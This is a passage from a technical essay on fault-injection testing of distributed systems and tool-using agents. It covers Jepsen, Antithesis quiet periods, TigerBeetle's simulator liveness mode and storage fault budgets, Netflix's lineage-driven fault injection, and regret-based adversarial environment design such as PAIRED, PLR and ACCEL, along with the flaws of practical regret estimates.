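The partition also makes some operations time out. Jepsen's checkers allow that a timed-out operation may or may not have taken effect, so they don't count this uncertainty, which the nemesis created, as a database error.

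Another test in the same tutorial has clients add numbers to a set and then read the whole set. Jepsen counts the database as correct if every successful addition appears in the final read. The state of the network does matter in this test, because a final read that times out because of a partition doesn't show which numbers the database kept. The network therefore has to heal before that read.

Jepsen leaves the choice of faults to its user, who studies the documentation and decides which crashes and partitions to try. Much of the failure model may be known only to that person. Alvaro and Tymon objected that this doesn't scale. As far as they knew, Jepsen's creator, Kyle Kingsbury, had found every bug reported using Jepsen by that time.

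Antithesis, a commercial testing platform, runs a customer's whole system in a controlled environment and injects faults at random moments. According to Antithesis' *Controlling faults*, partitions and other network faults are on by default, while customers have to ask for node crashes and clock changes. Customers can pause the faults during a run or at its end.

A test script can pause faults during a run by requesting a *quiet period* of a given number of seconds. Antithesis' *Pausing faults* explains that the platform then stops injecting faults, restores the network and restarts any containers it has killed (a container is a packaged program that runs in isolation from others). The script waits until the system looks healthy, checks a liveness property, such as that all replicas have converged on the same value, and continues its workload. The faults resume when the period ends. During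 an upgrade, this lets the tester check the system after each step without giving up the rest of the run.

To pause faults at the end of a test, the tester writes the check as an "eventually" or "finally" command, which runs after the faults stop. In their own tests, the etcd developers generate traffic while Antithesis injects faults, save the history of operations, and validate it in a "finally" command.

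Clock changes continue during a quiet period. A restarted container also needs time to come up, and a script that checks too early will report an ordinary startup delay as a failure, so Antithesis recommends retrying. Antithesis also warns in its documentation against using quiet periods to hide flaky behaviour. Pausing faults makes a liveness check fair, but it would make a safety check too lenient, because a system has a real bug if a property that should always hold does so only when the faults are off.

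### Repairing only part of the system

Restoring everything before a liveness check can miss bugs, because some systems get stuck only while a fault persists. TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, ran into this problem with its simulator, the VOPR. The simulator runs the database's production code with a simulated clock, network and disk. TigerBeetle's *Deterministic Simulation Testing* explains that a random seed determines the faults, so developers can replay any failure exactly, and that a minute of simulation is equivalent to days of real-world testing.

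TigerBeetle's *Simulation Testing For Liveness* (2023) describes a cluster of three replicas in which replica A can send messages but can't receive them. A receives nothing from the primary, the replica that puts requests in order, so it eventually requests a *view change*, the procedure for moving to a new primary. B and C receive the request and take part. A can't receive messages from the new primary either, so it requests another view change. The cluster keeps changing primaries and never resumes processing transactions, although B and C are healthy and can communicate with each other.

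At the time, the VOPR started and ended faults at random. It could have produced A's one-way link, but the link would eventually have healed, the view changes would have stopped, and the run would have passed. The VOPR also restarted every crashed replica eventually, which could hide any bug that leaves a replica stuck until it reboots. The developers had noticed and fixed the one-way link bug themselves, and wanted the VOPR to catch others like it.

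TigerBeetle's solution was to split each run of its simulator, the VOPR, into two modes. In *safety mode*, the simulator injects random faults and checks that the database's answers stay consistent. In *liveness mode*, which follows, it picks a core, a group of replicas just large enough to keep the cluster available. It restarts any core replicas that are down, heals all partitions between them, and makes every failure that involves a replica outside the core permanent. The simulation then continues for a while, and the core must process all the transactions even if replicas outside it lag behind. Marionette's *TigerBeetle Lessons*, notes from a smaller simulation project, adds that the VOPR also switches off storage faults in the core.

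This test is stricter than a full pause but still fair, because the core has everything TigerBeetle's protocol needs to make progress. After the random phase, the core may have to recover from almost any state.

Liveness mode soon found new bugs. In one, replica A was missing log entries 5 and 6. B had entry 6 but not 5, and C had entry 5 but not 6. A requested both entries at once and alternated its requests between the other two replicas to spread the load. It happened to always request entry 5 from B and entry 6 from C, so it received neither. In the old simulator, a restart of A would eventually have reset the alternation and hidden the problem.

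The size of the core depends on the database's guarantees. With the recommended cluster of six replicas, TigerBeetle guarantees that it will keep processing transactions with three working replicas if the primary is among them, and with four if it isn't. The adversary can therefore fairly crash three replicas if it spares the primary, but only two if one of them is the primary. As with gateway G in the payment task, a single limit for all replicas would be either too strict or too loose.

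### Sparing the last good copy

Storage faults need different treatment, because stopping them doesn't undo the damage. A node can resend a lost message once the network recovers, but if every copy of a block of data is gone, no protocol can bring it back.

The VOPR therefore restricts where storage faults may occur. Marionette's *Disk Fault Model* describes a component called the fault atlas. It limits which replicas and storage regions are eligible for faults, to prevent the simulator from destroying every recoverable copy at once.

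A useful fault budget has to count the surviving copies of each block, because the total number of faults doesn't determine whether the cluster can recover. TigerBeetle's developers describe a case in which every replica is missing six of nine blocks, but each block survives somewhere in the cluster. Suppose three replicas hold blocks 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 respectively. The adversary has destroyed 18 of the 27 copies, and full recovery is still possible. If it had destroyed only the three copies of block 1, full recovery would be impossible.

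Most consensus protocols would also have trouble in the first case, because they recover by copying the whole state from an intact replica, and no replica is intact. TigerBeetle keeps its replicas identical byte for byte, so a replica can fetch single blocks from wherever they survive. To check this, the simulator looks for any block that a replica still lacks after recovery and fails the run if another replica has a good copy.

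This check uses the damage that actually occurred, so it doesn't depend on the fault atlas having worked. It counts an unrecovered block as a database failure only if the database could have recovered it. TigerBeetle uses *protocol-aware recovery*, which provides a similar guarantee. According to *Protocol aware recovery for consensus-based storage* (2018), if at least one correct copy of a committed item exists, the system either recovers the item or waits for someone to repair it. Waiting gives up liveness for a time to preserve safety.

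TigerBeetle's developers apply the same idea to single replicas. A replica that restarts with a damaged log may need help from the cluster, but one with an intact log should normally recover alone. If all the replicas restarted together with intact logs and each waited for the others, the cluster would be stuck unnecessarily. The simulator tracks which faults it injected, so it can accept a request for help from a replica with a damaged log and fail the run if the log was intact. The developers allow one exception, for a particular mismatch between log records. A test that only sends requests from outside could miss a stuck replica, because a majority of replicas can still answer normally.

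Marionette's design sets more explicit budgets. By default, a single node gets at most one destructive disk fault per recovery window. In replicated systems, faults may hit individual replicas only while at least one quorum can still recover. A "destructive" setting removes the guard for tests in which recovery is meant to be impossible. These are mostly plans, and the project hasn't yet decided how a user would define a recovery window, but they show that a tester can make a budget explicit with a few short rules.

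FoundationDB, another distributed database, was one of the inspirations for TigerBeetle's simulator. Both projects keep their database code deterministic, so the same seed produces the same run. TigerBeetle also makes the stored bytes identical on every replica, which simplifies its search for surviving blocks. FoundationDB makes a narrower promise about failures. FoundationDB's *Fault Tolerance* claims that the database survives the loss of a single machine with no data loss and at most a few seconds of interruption. If several machines fail, some data may become unavailable. A liveness test based on that promise would remove one machine and allow a few seconds before requiring a response.

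### Lineage-driven injection on Netflix's live traffic

Alvaro and colleagues had less control when they brought lineage-driven fault injection to Netflix. Molly works only on programs written in a special language, and it has to rerun them. Netflix had too many programs to translate, and it ran all its failure tests in production, on real users' requests. It also couldn't replay a request faithfully, because the services' internal state and software versions kept changing and repeating a request might change something.

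The team worked around this by treating similar requests as reruns of one another. Two requests belong to the same class if they use the same services. The system must identify the class before the request runs, so a classifier predicts it from details such as the web address and device type. When a suitable request arrives, the system injects the faults being tested.

Netflix's traces show which services took part in a request, but not the fallbacks that a healthy request doesn't use. Like Molly, the search discovers these by injecting faults. For example, it disabled a cache that supplies the lists of videos a member sees after logging in. Users saw no error, because a fallback assembled the lists from several other services. From then on, the search never disabled that cache without also disabling part of the fallback.

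The team judged whether requests had failed using reports from customers' devices about whether the customers had been able to browse and stream. Status codes were unreliable because some applications returned the code for success along with an error that the customer could see. Each experiment affected several requests and counted as a bug only if more than 75 percent of them failed. This threshold filters out unrelated glitches, but it also excludes a fault that breaks half the requests.

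Sometimes no reports came back because the fault had also broken the reporting mechanism, so the team treated missing data as a failure. They accepted that this would cause some false alarms because they would rather investigate those than miss a real outage.

Their case study was "App Boot", the request that starts the Netflix application and loads the first list of videos. The request involved dozens of services and hundreds of points where a fault could occur. Trying every combination would have taken roughly 2¹⁰⁰ experiments, the number of ways to choose which of 100 components to break. The search covered the space in just under 200 experiments. By the time the paper appeared in October 2016, the search had found 11 new critical failures that could stop customers from streaming. Several of them required a combination of faults.

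"Covered" is a weaker claim here than Molly's certification, because Molly reruns the same program, whereas two Netflix requests in the same class can take different paths, for instance when one finds its data in a cache. The 75 percent rule also can't distinguish a request with no fallback from one whose fallback is broken, because both fail every time.

The team also injected faults into only a small fraction of requests, to protect customers rather than to make the test winnable.

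### What justifies a small budget?

A tester can justify a small fault budget by what the system promises, as with TigerBeetle's six replicas, or by evidence from real failures, since most bugs may not need many faults. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan et al., 2014) studied 198 failures that users had reported in five distributed systems. Three nodes were enough to reproduce 98 percent of them, and 90 percent needed no more than three input events. These events include ordinary ones, such as starting a service or writing a file, so the number of faults was often even smaller.

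In *Redundancy Does Not Imply Fault Tolerance*, Ganesan, Alagappan and colleagues (2017) tested eight storage systems, including Redis, Cassandra and Kafka. They injected one fault at a time into one block on one node, either corrupted data or a failed read or write. Some of these faults led to lost or unavailable data even though other nodes held copies.

Alvaro and Tymon suggest limiting the kinds of fault as well. Any fault in a service appears to its caller as an explicit error, a corrupted response or a delay. They argue that ordinary unit tests can cover errors and corruption, and conjecture that injecting only delays between components would address most fault-tolerance bugs. They present no experiment to support this. The approach also suits services with well-tested error handling better than AI agents, which Mazumder and Lia found mostly failed by trusting wrong tool outputs.

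Other bugs need more faults or subtler ones. The Kafka bug needs a temporary partition followed by a crash, so a budget of one fault would miss it. TigerBeetle's repair bug needs particular entries to be missing from particular replicas. TigerBeetle's *February in TigerLand* (2025) reports two more bugs that appeared when the simulator corrupted individual bytes instead of whole disk sectors. One involved damage confined to a block's padding, the unused space after its data. The code relied on that space always containing zeros. Legolas, a fault-injection tool published in 2024, focuses on the timing of faults. It injected them at carefully chosen points in the code of six heavily tested systems and found 20 new bugs in which part of a service failed while the rest kept running.

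These cases don't need many faults, but they do need precise control over where and when a fault strikes and what it damages. A budget that only counts faults doesn't provide that control. Users had already run into and reported the failures in Yuan's sample, so it probably underrepresents rare combinations of faults, which an adversary is good at finding. It makes sense to start a search with one or two faults of many different kinds, then raise the number up to the most that the system is specified to survive.

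## Regret as a guard against impossible environments

The tests described so far keep the adversary fair by restricting or repairing the faults it injects, and someone has to write those restrictions. A different approach rewards the adversary only when another policy could have done better than the agent, so it gains nothing from an episode that no policy can win.

Dennis and colleagues developed this idea for training agents rather than testing them. The difference matters because some of their results concern an agent that keeps learning while the adversary works, and a tester usually keeps the agent fixed.

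### Environments with free parameters

In *unsupervised environment design*, a developer decides how an environment works but leaves some features as *free parameters*, and a program chooses their values. In a maze, the free parameters might be the positions of the walls and the goal. In a simulation of a robot that picks objects out of a warehouse bin, they might be the positions of the objects. The values can change from one step to the next, so they can also describe a push that the robot receives at a particular moment. In the payment task, each fault set is one setting of the free parameters, because it specifies which tools fail and on which calls.

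An *environment policy* is the rule that chooses the values. It takes the agent's current policy and returns a probability distribution over the possible settings. Dennis and colleagues compare three environment policies and match each to an older rule from decision theory for making choices when the probabilities are unknown.

*Domain randomization* gives every setting the same probability regardless of the agent, which corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason. It rarely produces structure, since blocks scattered at random almost never form the corridors of a maze. It also produces impossible episodes in proportion to their share of the settings. In the payment task, choosing uniformly among the combinations of working and lost tools would waste five runs in eight on impossible episodes.

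The minimax adversary corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin principle, which judges a policy by its worst outcome.

The third environment policy is based on *regret*, which Leonard Savage proposed as a basis for decisions in 1951. For a policy π and a setting θ,

Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ),

where U(π, θ) is the return, or total reward in an episode, that π can expect under θ. The first term is the best return that any policy could get under the same setting. A regret adversary chooses the setting where the agent falls furthest short of it.

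### Three fault sets, two different choices

Suppose an agent in the payment task earns 1 for a correct payment and 0 otherwise, so its average return equals its success rate. A tester runs this agent and a strong reference agent many times under each of three fault sets. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

| Fault set | Reference agent | Agent under test | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
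| A down for the whole run | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| G times out, without paying, until call 6 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| A and B both down for the whole run | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minimax adversary is scored only on the agent's own return, so it takes down both A and B. The regret adversary takes down only A. That fault is much more useful to the developer because it shows that the agent usually fails to switch to a working archive.

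An unwinnable episode has zero regret because the best achievable return is zero and the agent can't fall below it. An episode that the agent already handles perfectly also has zero regret. Regret therefore steers the search away from episodes that are too hard or too easy, but the tester can't tell from a score of zero which of the two an episode is.

### How PAIRED estimates regret

Computing regret exactly would require the best possible policy for every setting, which is generally unavailable, so Dennis and colleagues substitute a second learning agent. Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three programs at once: the *adversary*, which chooses the free parameters; the *protagonist*, which the developer wants to train; and the *antagonist*, the second agent, which attempts the same environments as the protagonist.

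In each round, the adversary chooses a setting, and the protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes under it. PAIRED then computes

estimated regret = best return of the antagonist − mean return of the protagonist.

The adversary and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. All three update their policies, and the next round begins.

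Suppose A is down and each agent plays five episodes. The antagonist's returns are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the protagonist's are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The antagonist's best return is 1 and the protagonist's mean is 0.2, so the estimated regret is 0.8. If A and B are both down, all ten returns are 0, so the estimated regret is also 0. Dennis and colleagues found that using the antagonist's best return made the adversary's reward less noisy, although a single lucky episode can inflate the estimate.

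They also tried training the protagonist and the antagonist on the environment's ordinary reward, leaving only the adversary to maximise regret. The agents then learned to solve longer mazes. The researchers suspect that regret is a noisy reward for an agent because it depends partly on how well the other agent happened to play.

A reward for finishing quickly steers the adversary towards easy episodes that the protagonist still fails. In the maze experiments, an agent that reached the goal on step M of at most T earned 1 − 0.9 × M/T. With a limit of 250 steps, the antagonist earns 0.91 for reaching a nearby goal on step 25 and 0.28 for reaching a distant one on step 200. If the protagonist fails both mazes, the adversary earns more than three times as much for the easy one. Once the protagonist learns to solve the easy maze, the adversary has to find a harder one. Dennis and colleagues count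 on this to produce a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that get harder as the agent improves. A tester could use the same effect by subtracting a little from the reward for each tool call, which would favour faults that a competent agent can get around quickly.

### What the theorems guarantee

A *minimax regret policy* is a policy whose largest regret over all settings is as small as possible. Theorem 1 states when such a policy is sure to succeed wherever success is possible. It has three conditions:

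- Every return counts as either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max, and every success is worth more than every failure.
- The gap between the worst success and the best failure, S_min − F_max, is larger than the spread among successes, S_max − S_min, and larger than the spread among failures, F_max − F_min.
- Some single policy succeeds in every setting where any policy can succeed.

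The proof uses the policy from the last condition, which succeeds wherever success is possible. Its regret in those settings is at most the spread among successes, which is less than the gap, C. Where success is impossible, every policy fails, so its regret is at most the spread among failures, which is also less than C. Its regret is therefore below C in every setting, so a minimax regret policy's worst-case regret must also be below C. A policy that fails where it could have succeeded has a regret of at least C, so a minimax regret policy never fails in a winnable setting.

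Dennis and colleagues give two small examples in which rules other than minimax regret select the wrong policy. In one, policy A earns 0 in both settings, while policy B earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Only a return of 75 or more counts as success. Maximin selects A because its worst return is 0 rather than −1, and so misses the only possible success. Minimax regret selects B because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for A.

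In the other example, policy A earns 75 in each of five settings. Five other policies each earn 100 in four settings and 0 in a different fifth one. When settings are chosen at random, these policies average 80, so they look better than A. But A's largest regret is 25, while each of the others has a regret of 100 in the setting where it earns 0.

Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the protagonist in PAIRED has a minimax regret policy. The three programs must be in a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that none of them can gain by changing its own policy alone, and the adversary and the antagonist must also be unable to gain by changing their policies together. The proof treats the adversary and the antagonist as one player that gains exactly what the protagonist loses. The result then follows from the standard minimax theorem for two-player games of this kind.

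The adversary and the antagonist have to coordinate because regret depends on both of them. If the antagonist has never learned to use archive B, the adversary gains nothing by taking down A, and if the adversary never takes down A, the antagonist has no reason to learn about B. For cases where the two don't coordinate, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every setting, which is a weak guarantee when the antagonist is weak.

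Neither theorem shows that training will reach an equilibrium. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) stress the same limit for their own extension of the theory. The equilibrium matters less to someone testing a fixed agent, who needs a reference agent good enough to win the winnable episodes and a search that finds the largest gap between the two agents.

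### Partial credit breaks the guard

An unwinnable episode has zero regret only if all failures earn the same reward. Many tasks give partial credit, so one agent can earn more than another even when both fail.

Suppose the tester gives an agent 0.4 for fetching the correct invoice without paying it. If the adversary takes down G for the whole run, no agent can pay, but the reference agent still fetches the invoice every time and earns 0.4. The agent under test often starts by checking whether G is up and uses all its calls retrying, so it fetches the invoice in only a quarter of its runs and averages 0.1. The regret is 0.3, so the adversary is rewarded even though no agent could have completed the task.

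Partial credit can also lower the regret of winnable episodes, because the agent earns something even when it fails. Under the timeouts at G, the agent succeeded in 70 percent of its runs. If it fetched the invoice in all the others, its average return rises from 0.7 to 0.82 and its regret falls from 0.3 to 0.18. The search then ranks the permanent loss of G, which is unwinnable, above the winnable timeouts. Taking down A still ranks first if the agent fetches no invoice in the runs it fails there. Once the developer fixes that weakness, however, the permanent loss of G has the highest regret.

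Theorem 1 still applies in this example because the gap between the best failure and a success, 0.6, is larger than the spread of failure scores, which range from 0 to 0.4. It no longer applies once partial credit reaches 0.5. But the theorem describes the policy an agent reaches after minimising its worst regret. It doesn't guarantee that the adversary will avoid unwinnable episodes during training, and it doesn't help a tester who never trains the agent.

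The maze experiments have the opposite problem. The agent always earned 0 for failing a maze, so regret was zero on impossible mazes. But it earned between 0.1 and 1 for a success, depending on speed. That range of 0.9 is much larger than the 0.1 gap between the slowest success and a failure, so the mazes didn't satisfy the conditions of Theorem 1. A minimax regret policy could in principle give up on long mazes, where even a perfect agent earns little, to finish short ones faster.

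Partial credit is common in practical tasks. In *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, an agent filling in a form with N fields earns 1/N for each correct value, on top of a reward for completing the task. If one field were broken, an agent that filled in the others would still outscore one that filled in none. A simple precaution is to base the adversary's reward on full success alone and use partial credit only for other purposes, such as training the agent.

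### Episodes that only foresight can win

Theorem 1 also fails if no single policy can succeed in every winnable setting. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the left end in one and at the right end in the other, and the agent can't tell which maze it is in. It earns 1 for choosing the correct end and −1 for the wrong one. The best it can do is guess, which gives an average return of 0, while the best policy for either maze alone earns 1. The regret is therefore 1 in both mazes, and training can't reduce it.

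The example also includes ordinary mazes, where the agent can still learn but a success is worth only 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret therefore keeps choosing the T-shaped mazes, and the agent stops improving, which the paper calls *regret stagnation*.

The two contradictory invoices from the payment task work the same way. If each invoice is equally likely to be the false one, the agent's regret is at least 0.5, more than the 0.3 it had when G timed out. Searching for high regret avoids episodes that nobody can win even with foresight, but it can favor episodes that are winnable only with foresight.

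A learned antagonist doesn't prevent this, even though it never sees the fault set. If the adversary keeps making A's invoice the false one, the antagonist can learn to trust B every time and win as reliably as if it knew the fault.

The paper's remedy for regret stagnation, an algorithm called ReMiDi, trains in stages. Once an adversary and an agent have converged on the settings with the highest regret, ReMiDi fixes the agent's behaviour in the situations that arise there. It then starts a new adversary on the remaining settings and repeats the process. The agent's worst regret on those remaining settings can't increase from one stage to the next. A tester with a fixed agent can't retrain it, but can borrow part of the idea by setting aside fault sets whose regret cannot be reduced and searching the rest.

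### The maze and hopper experiments

Dennis and colleagues first tested PAIRED on mazes in a grid of 13 by 13 free squares. The agent saw only a small area around itself. The adversary placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks. They compared agents trained with PAIRED, with a minimax adversary and on randomly generated mazes, testing them all on mazes they had not seen in training. They trained each method with five random seeds and gave each trained agent ten attempts at every test maze, so each method had 50 attempts per maze. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded on the hand-designed mazes Labyrinth and Maze.

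| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Random choice | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED's 18 percent on Maze is nine successes in 50 attempts by only five trained agents, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers had also chosen the training settings by testing them on other mazes, including a different labyrinth. All three methods did well in simpler test environments with few obstacles, and PAIRED's advantage appeared when the route to the goal was long and winding.

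The second experiment used the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The adversary applied extra turning forces to its joints. The limit on these forces rose from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength over 300 training iterations. After that, the minimax adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there. The PAIRED adversary also lowered the reward but left the task feasible, and the resulting agents coped better with changes to the robot's mass and the friction. The paper doesn't report how many seeds this experiment used.

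The hopper result shows both kinds of guard. While the force limit was low, it worked like a fault budget, and even the minimax adversary could not make it impossible for the robot to move. Once the limit had risen, only the regret reward kept the task possible.

Later work kept regret but found better ways to search for environments where it is high. Jiang and colleagues generated mazes at random and repeatedly trained the agent on those with the highest estimated regret. After 250 million training steps, their agents did significantly better than PAIRED's had after 3 billion. In a car-racing simulation, PAIRED's adversary settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist drove poorly even on those. These results are encouraging for fault testing, because generating fault sets at random and keeping those with the highest regret is far easier than training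 an adversary.

The original version of PAIRED also failed to learn in the web-navigation experiments, partly because the two agents earned similar rewards early in training and the estimated regret was close to zero. The researchers changed the method so that whichever agent did better served as the antagonist. They also added a budget for the number of elements the adversary could put on a site, which pushed it to add fewer elements while the better agent was failing and more once that agent began to succeed. The budget improved the original and modified versions, and agents trained with both changes completed more than 80 percent of the easiest test tasks.

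### Regret for language-model agents

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) presents PAIRED as the forerunner of methods that automatically design environments for reasoning models. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies regret to language models that play games and call tools. One model writes the environments as programs and also learns to solve them. For each environment, it writes a short hint that may explain the strategy but must not give away the answer. The model then attempts the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. The estimated regret is the average return with the hint minus the average return without it, so the model with the hint takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist.

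This makes a second agent unnecessary, but high regret now means that more information would have helped the agent. In a fault test, a hint such as "A's invoice is wrong" would help a great deal, even if the agent had no way to discover the error. A fairer hint would recommend a strategy the agent could have worked out from the replies it received, such as trying the archive when the live service is down.

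Liu and colleagues base only 40 percent of the reward for designing an environment on regret. The other 60 percent depends on the model's success rate without the hint and is highest for rates between 40 and 60 percent. Every environment also has to pass validity checks. In the tool-use setting, one check requires a language model to judge that some tool can satisfy each success criterion. The agent in that setting earns its reward only if it completes every instruction, which avoids the partial-credit problem. The games, however, award partial credit, and the average number of partial reward levels per game grew from 2.2 to 4.0 during training.

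The largest model Liu and colleagues trained, with 30 billion parameters, improved from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tool use. After training on games, its average score on eight reasoning and coding tests rose from 50.2 to 58.3. When they replaced the whole design reward with one based on how far the model's success departed from its recent average, the score was 55.9. This comparison supports the combined reward but doesn't show how much of the gain came from regret. They acknowledge having no proof that hint-based regret produces the best curriculum. They also trained agents on new tasks rather than injecting faults into existing ones, so their results reveal little about how well the method would find an agent's weaknesses under faults.

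### Does regret replace a failure model?

With regret, the tester doesn't have to work out in advance how many faults the task can survive. In the payment task, the tester doesn't need to specify that G has no substitute, because taking down G gives a regret of zero when only full success counts. This helps when there are many tools and nobody has listed their possible substitutes.

Using regret requires a second policy, the reference agent, that wins where winning is possible. If the reference agent has the same weakness as the agent under test, both fail and the regret is zero, so the search misses a bug it should find. Running the reference agent also takes extra compute for every fault set, whereas a failure model needs no second agent.

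Limiting the adversary helped even when it was maximising regret. Dennis and colleagues tried a maze adversary that could fill every square with a block. The agents trained with it solved mazes with an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 when the adversary could place at most 50 blocks. They suspect that an untrained adversary with this much freedom produced mostly impossible mazes, so both agents failed every time, the regret was always zero, and the adversary had nothing to learn from. They suggest choosing the free parameters so that even random settings are often solvable.

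Regret also doesn't measure whether a fault is realistic. Suppose archive B works only on odd-numbered calls while A is down, and the reference agent notices the pattern but the agent under test doesn't. The regret may be very high, although no real archive is likely to behave that way. Jiang and colleagues similarly note that training can't be expected to prepare agents for the environments they will eventually face if the free parameters don't describe those environments well, and that suitable parameters can be hard to choose.

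A tester can therefore use a failure model to set which faults are allowed, and regret to choose among them. For example, the model for the payment task might allow one permanent outage at any tool and up to six timeouts at G. This still permits a permanent outage at G, but if only full success counts, the regret search chooses one at A instead.

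## Where estimates of regret go wrong

Nobody has the best possible policy for a realistic task, so practical methods estimate regret by replacing that policy's score with something they can compute, such as a second agent's score, the agent's own best score or a prediction of how well the agent should do. These estimates are usually low for unwinnable episodes, as they should be. They are less reliable for episodes that are winnable but too hard for the agent, and for episodes decided by chance.

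### A weak antagonist and a lucky one

If neither PAIRED's protagonist nor its antagonist ever wins an episode, the estimated regret is zero, whether the episode is impossible or just hard. Suppose A is down and B times out until call 9. A patient agent keeps trying B, gets the invoice on call 10 and pays it on call 11. If the protagonist and antagonist both give up after five errors, the estimated regret is zero and the search discards the episode, even though its true regret is 1.

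The antagonist can also keep the search on episodes that are too easy. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, traced PAIRED's failure in the car-racing simulation to early tracks that exploited the protagonist's weaknesses. Although both agents trained on the same tracks with the same learning algorithm, the protagonist never caught up. After 5 million training steps, it still couldn't drive simple round tracks. One proposed remedy is to have the protagonist imitate the antagonist. Someone testing a fixed agent would want to find such a track, because failing an easy episode is a clear weakness, but would then want the search to move on.

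Another error comes from comparing the antagonist's best return with the protagonist's mean. Suppose both agents win 30 percent of the time and the antagonist gets four attempts. It fails all four with probability 0.7⁴, or 0.24, so its best return averages 0.76. The estimated regret is 0.46, although the agents are equally good. For two agents with the same success rate p and n attempts by the antagonist, the average estimate is

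1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − p.

This is zero if p is 0 or 1 and positive in between (when n is at least 2). As n grows, it approaches 1 − p for any p above zero, so one lucky win counts as proof that some policy could win every time. That inference is sometimes right, but it fails if G refuses all payments in a random 70 percent of runs. No policy can then win more than 30 percent of the time, so an agent that wins that often has no regret, yet the estimate is 0.46. Comparing the two means removes this bias but adds the noise that Dennis and colleagues wanted to avoid.

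Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models*, estimate regret without a second agent. They train a model to predict the distribution of the agent's returns in a given environment, then subtract the average of all the predicted returns from the average of the best ones. The estimate changes smoothly with the environment's parameters, so a generator can follow its gradient towards higher regret. But the method compares the agent only with itself, so any spread in its returns counts as regret and consistent failure counts as none. If the best tenth of returns serves as the reference, the randomly refusing gateway has an estimated regret of 0.7.

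### Scores based on the agent's own predictions

Jiang and colleagues used a version of *Prioritized Level Replay* (PLR) on randomly generated mazes. PLR keeps the highest-scoring *levels*, which are environments with fixed parameters, in a buffer and reuses them for training. In their version, the agent learns only from levels in the buffer, which gives the method a minimax regret guarantee at equilibrium.

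*ACCEL*, introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), also makes small random edits to levels it has just replayed and keeps the edited versions that score highly. In the maze experiments, ACCEL started from empty rooms and added or removed blocks. With the best and worst results left out, its agents solved nearly all the test mazes, while PLR's agents solved less than 80 percent.

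ACCEL relies on the assumption that levels close to a high-regret level also have high regret. Faults can easily violate this assumption. In the payment task, taking down A gives a regret of 0.8, but one more edit that also takes down B reduces the regret to zero.

PLR and ACCEL need a score for every level they generate. They get it from the *value function*, V, which many reinforcement-learning agents learn alongside their policy and which predicts the return still to come from the current observation. Jiang and colleagues proposed two such scores. The first is *positive value loss*:

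(1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ , 0 ), where δₖ = rₖ + γV(oₖ₊₁) − V(oₖ).

T is the length of the episode, rₖ is the reward at step k and oₖ is the observation. Both sums run to the end of the episode. The discount γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and λ sets how far ahead the score looks. The term δₖ is the prediction error at one step, and it is positive when the step went better than predicted. The second score is *maximum Monte Carlo*:

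(1/T) Σₜ ( R_max − V(oₜ) ),

where R_max is the highest return the agent has achieved on that level so far.

In a pass/fail task with γ and λ both set to 1, the prediction errors from step t onwards add up to the return still to come minus V(oₜ). Suppose V correctly predicts the success rate p throughout the episode. A win contributes 1 − p to positive value loss and a failure contributes nothing, so the score averages p(1 − p). Maximum Monte Carlo equals 1 − p once the agent has won at least once. Its expected value after n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − p, the same as for PAIRED with two equal agents. It therefore overrates lucky wins in the same way.

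An unwinnable episode scores low on both positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo, because no run goes better than predicted and R_max never rises. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* why hard episodes also score low. Positive value loss is high when the agent does better than expected, but agents usually do worse than expected in hard episodes. Maximum Monte Carlo is high only if at least one run gets a high return, which is unlikely in the hardest episodes.

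Errors in V distort the scores further. If an agent wins an episode every time but V predicts only 0.4, both measures give the episode a score of 0.6. An episode that the agent wins 20 percent of the time, with correct predictions, gets a positive value loss of only 0.16. The search would therefore prefer the first episode, even though it has no regret. The original PLR used the average absolute prediction error, which is worse for a fault search because it gives an unwinnable episode with a predicted return of 0.9 a score of 0.9. *PACE* (2026) describes the remaining trade-off between scores that depend on V, which are affected by its errors, and scores based on actual returns, which are noisy and need many more runs.

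Many language-model agents have no readable value function, so testers often can't compute these two scores for them, though they can always measure the success rate.

### Do the scores track regret?

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked these scores in JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot drives to a goal using distance readings from a laser scanner. Using an agent trained with PLR, they collected 2,500 random levels, divided equally into ten groups by how often the agent solved them. They then ran the agent on these levels again and compared the scores with its success rates.

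Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with p(1 − p) and correlated slightly and positively with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with p(1 − p), but it varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered often ranked alongside those it could still learn from. If V had been accurate, positive value loss should have matched p(1 − p) closely. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that V was inaccurate because the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

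They conclude that the scores follow success rate instead of regret, although they did not compute regret. For a winnable pass/fail level, regret is roughly 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate, so a score that rises with p ranks such levels in the wrong order. The evidence supports their conclusion for this simulation, but the correlation was weak and came from a single trained agent.

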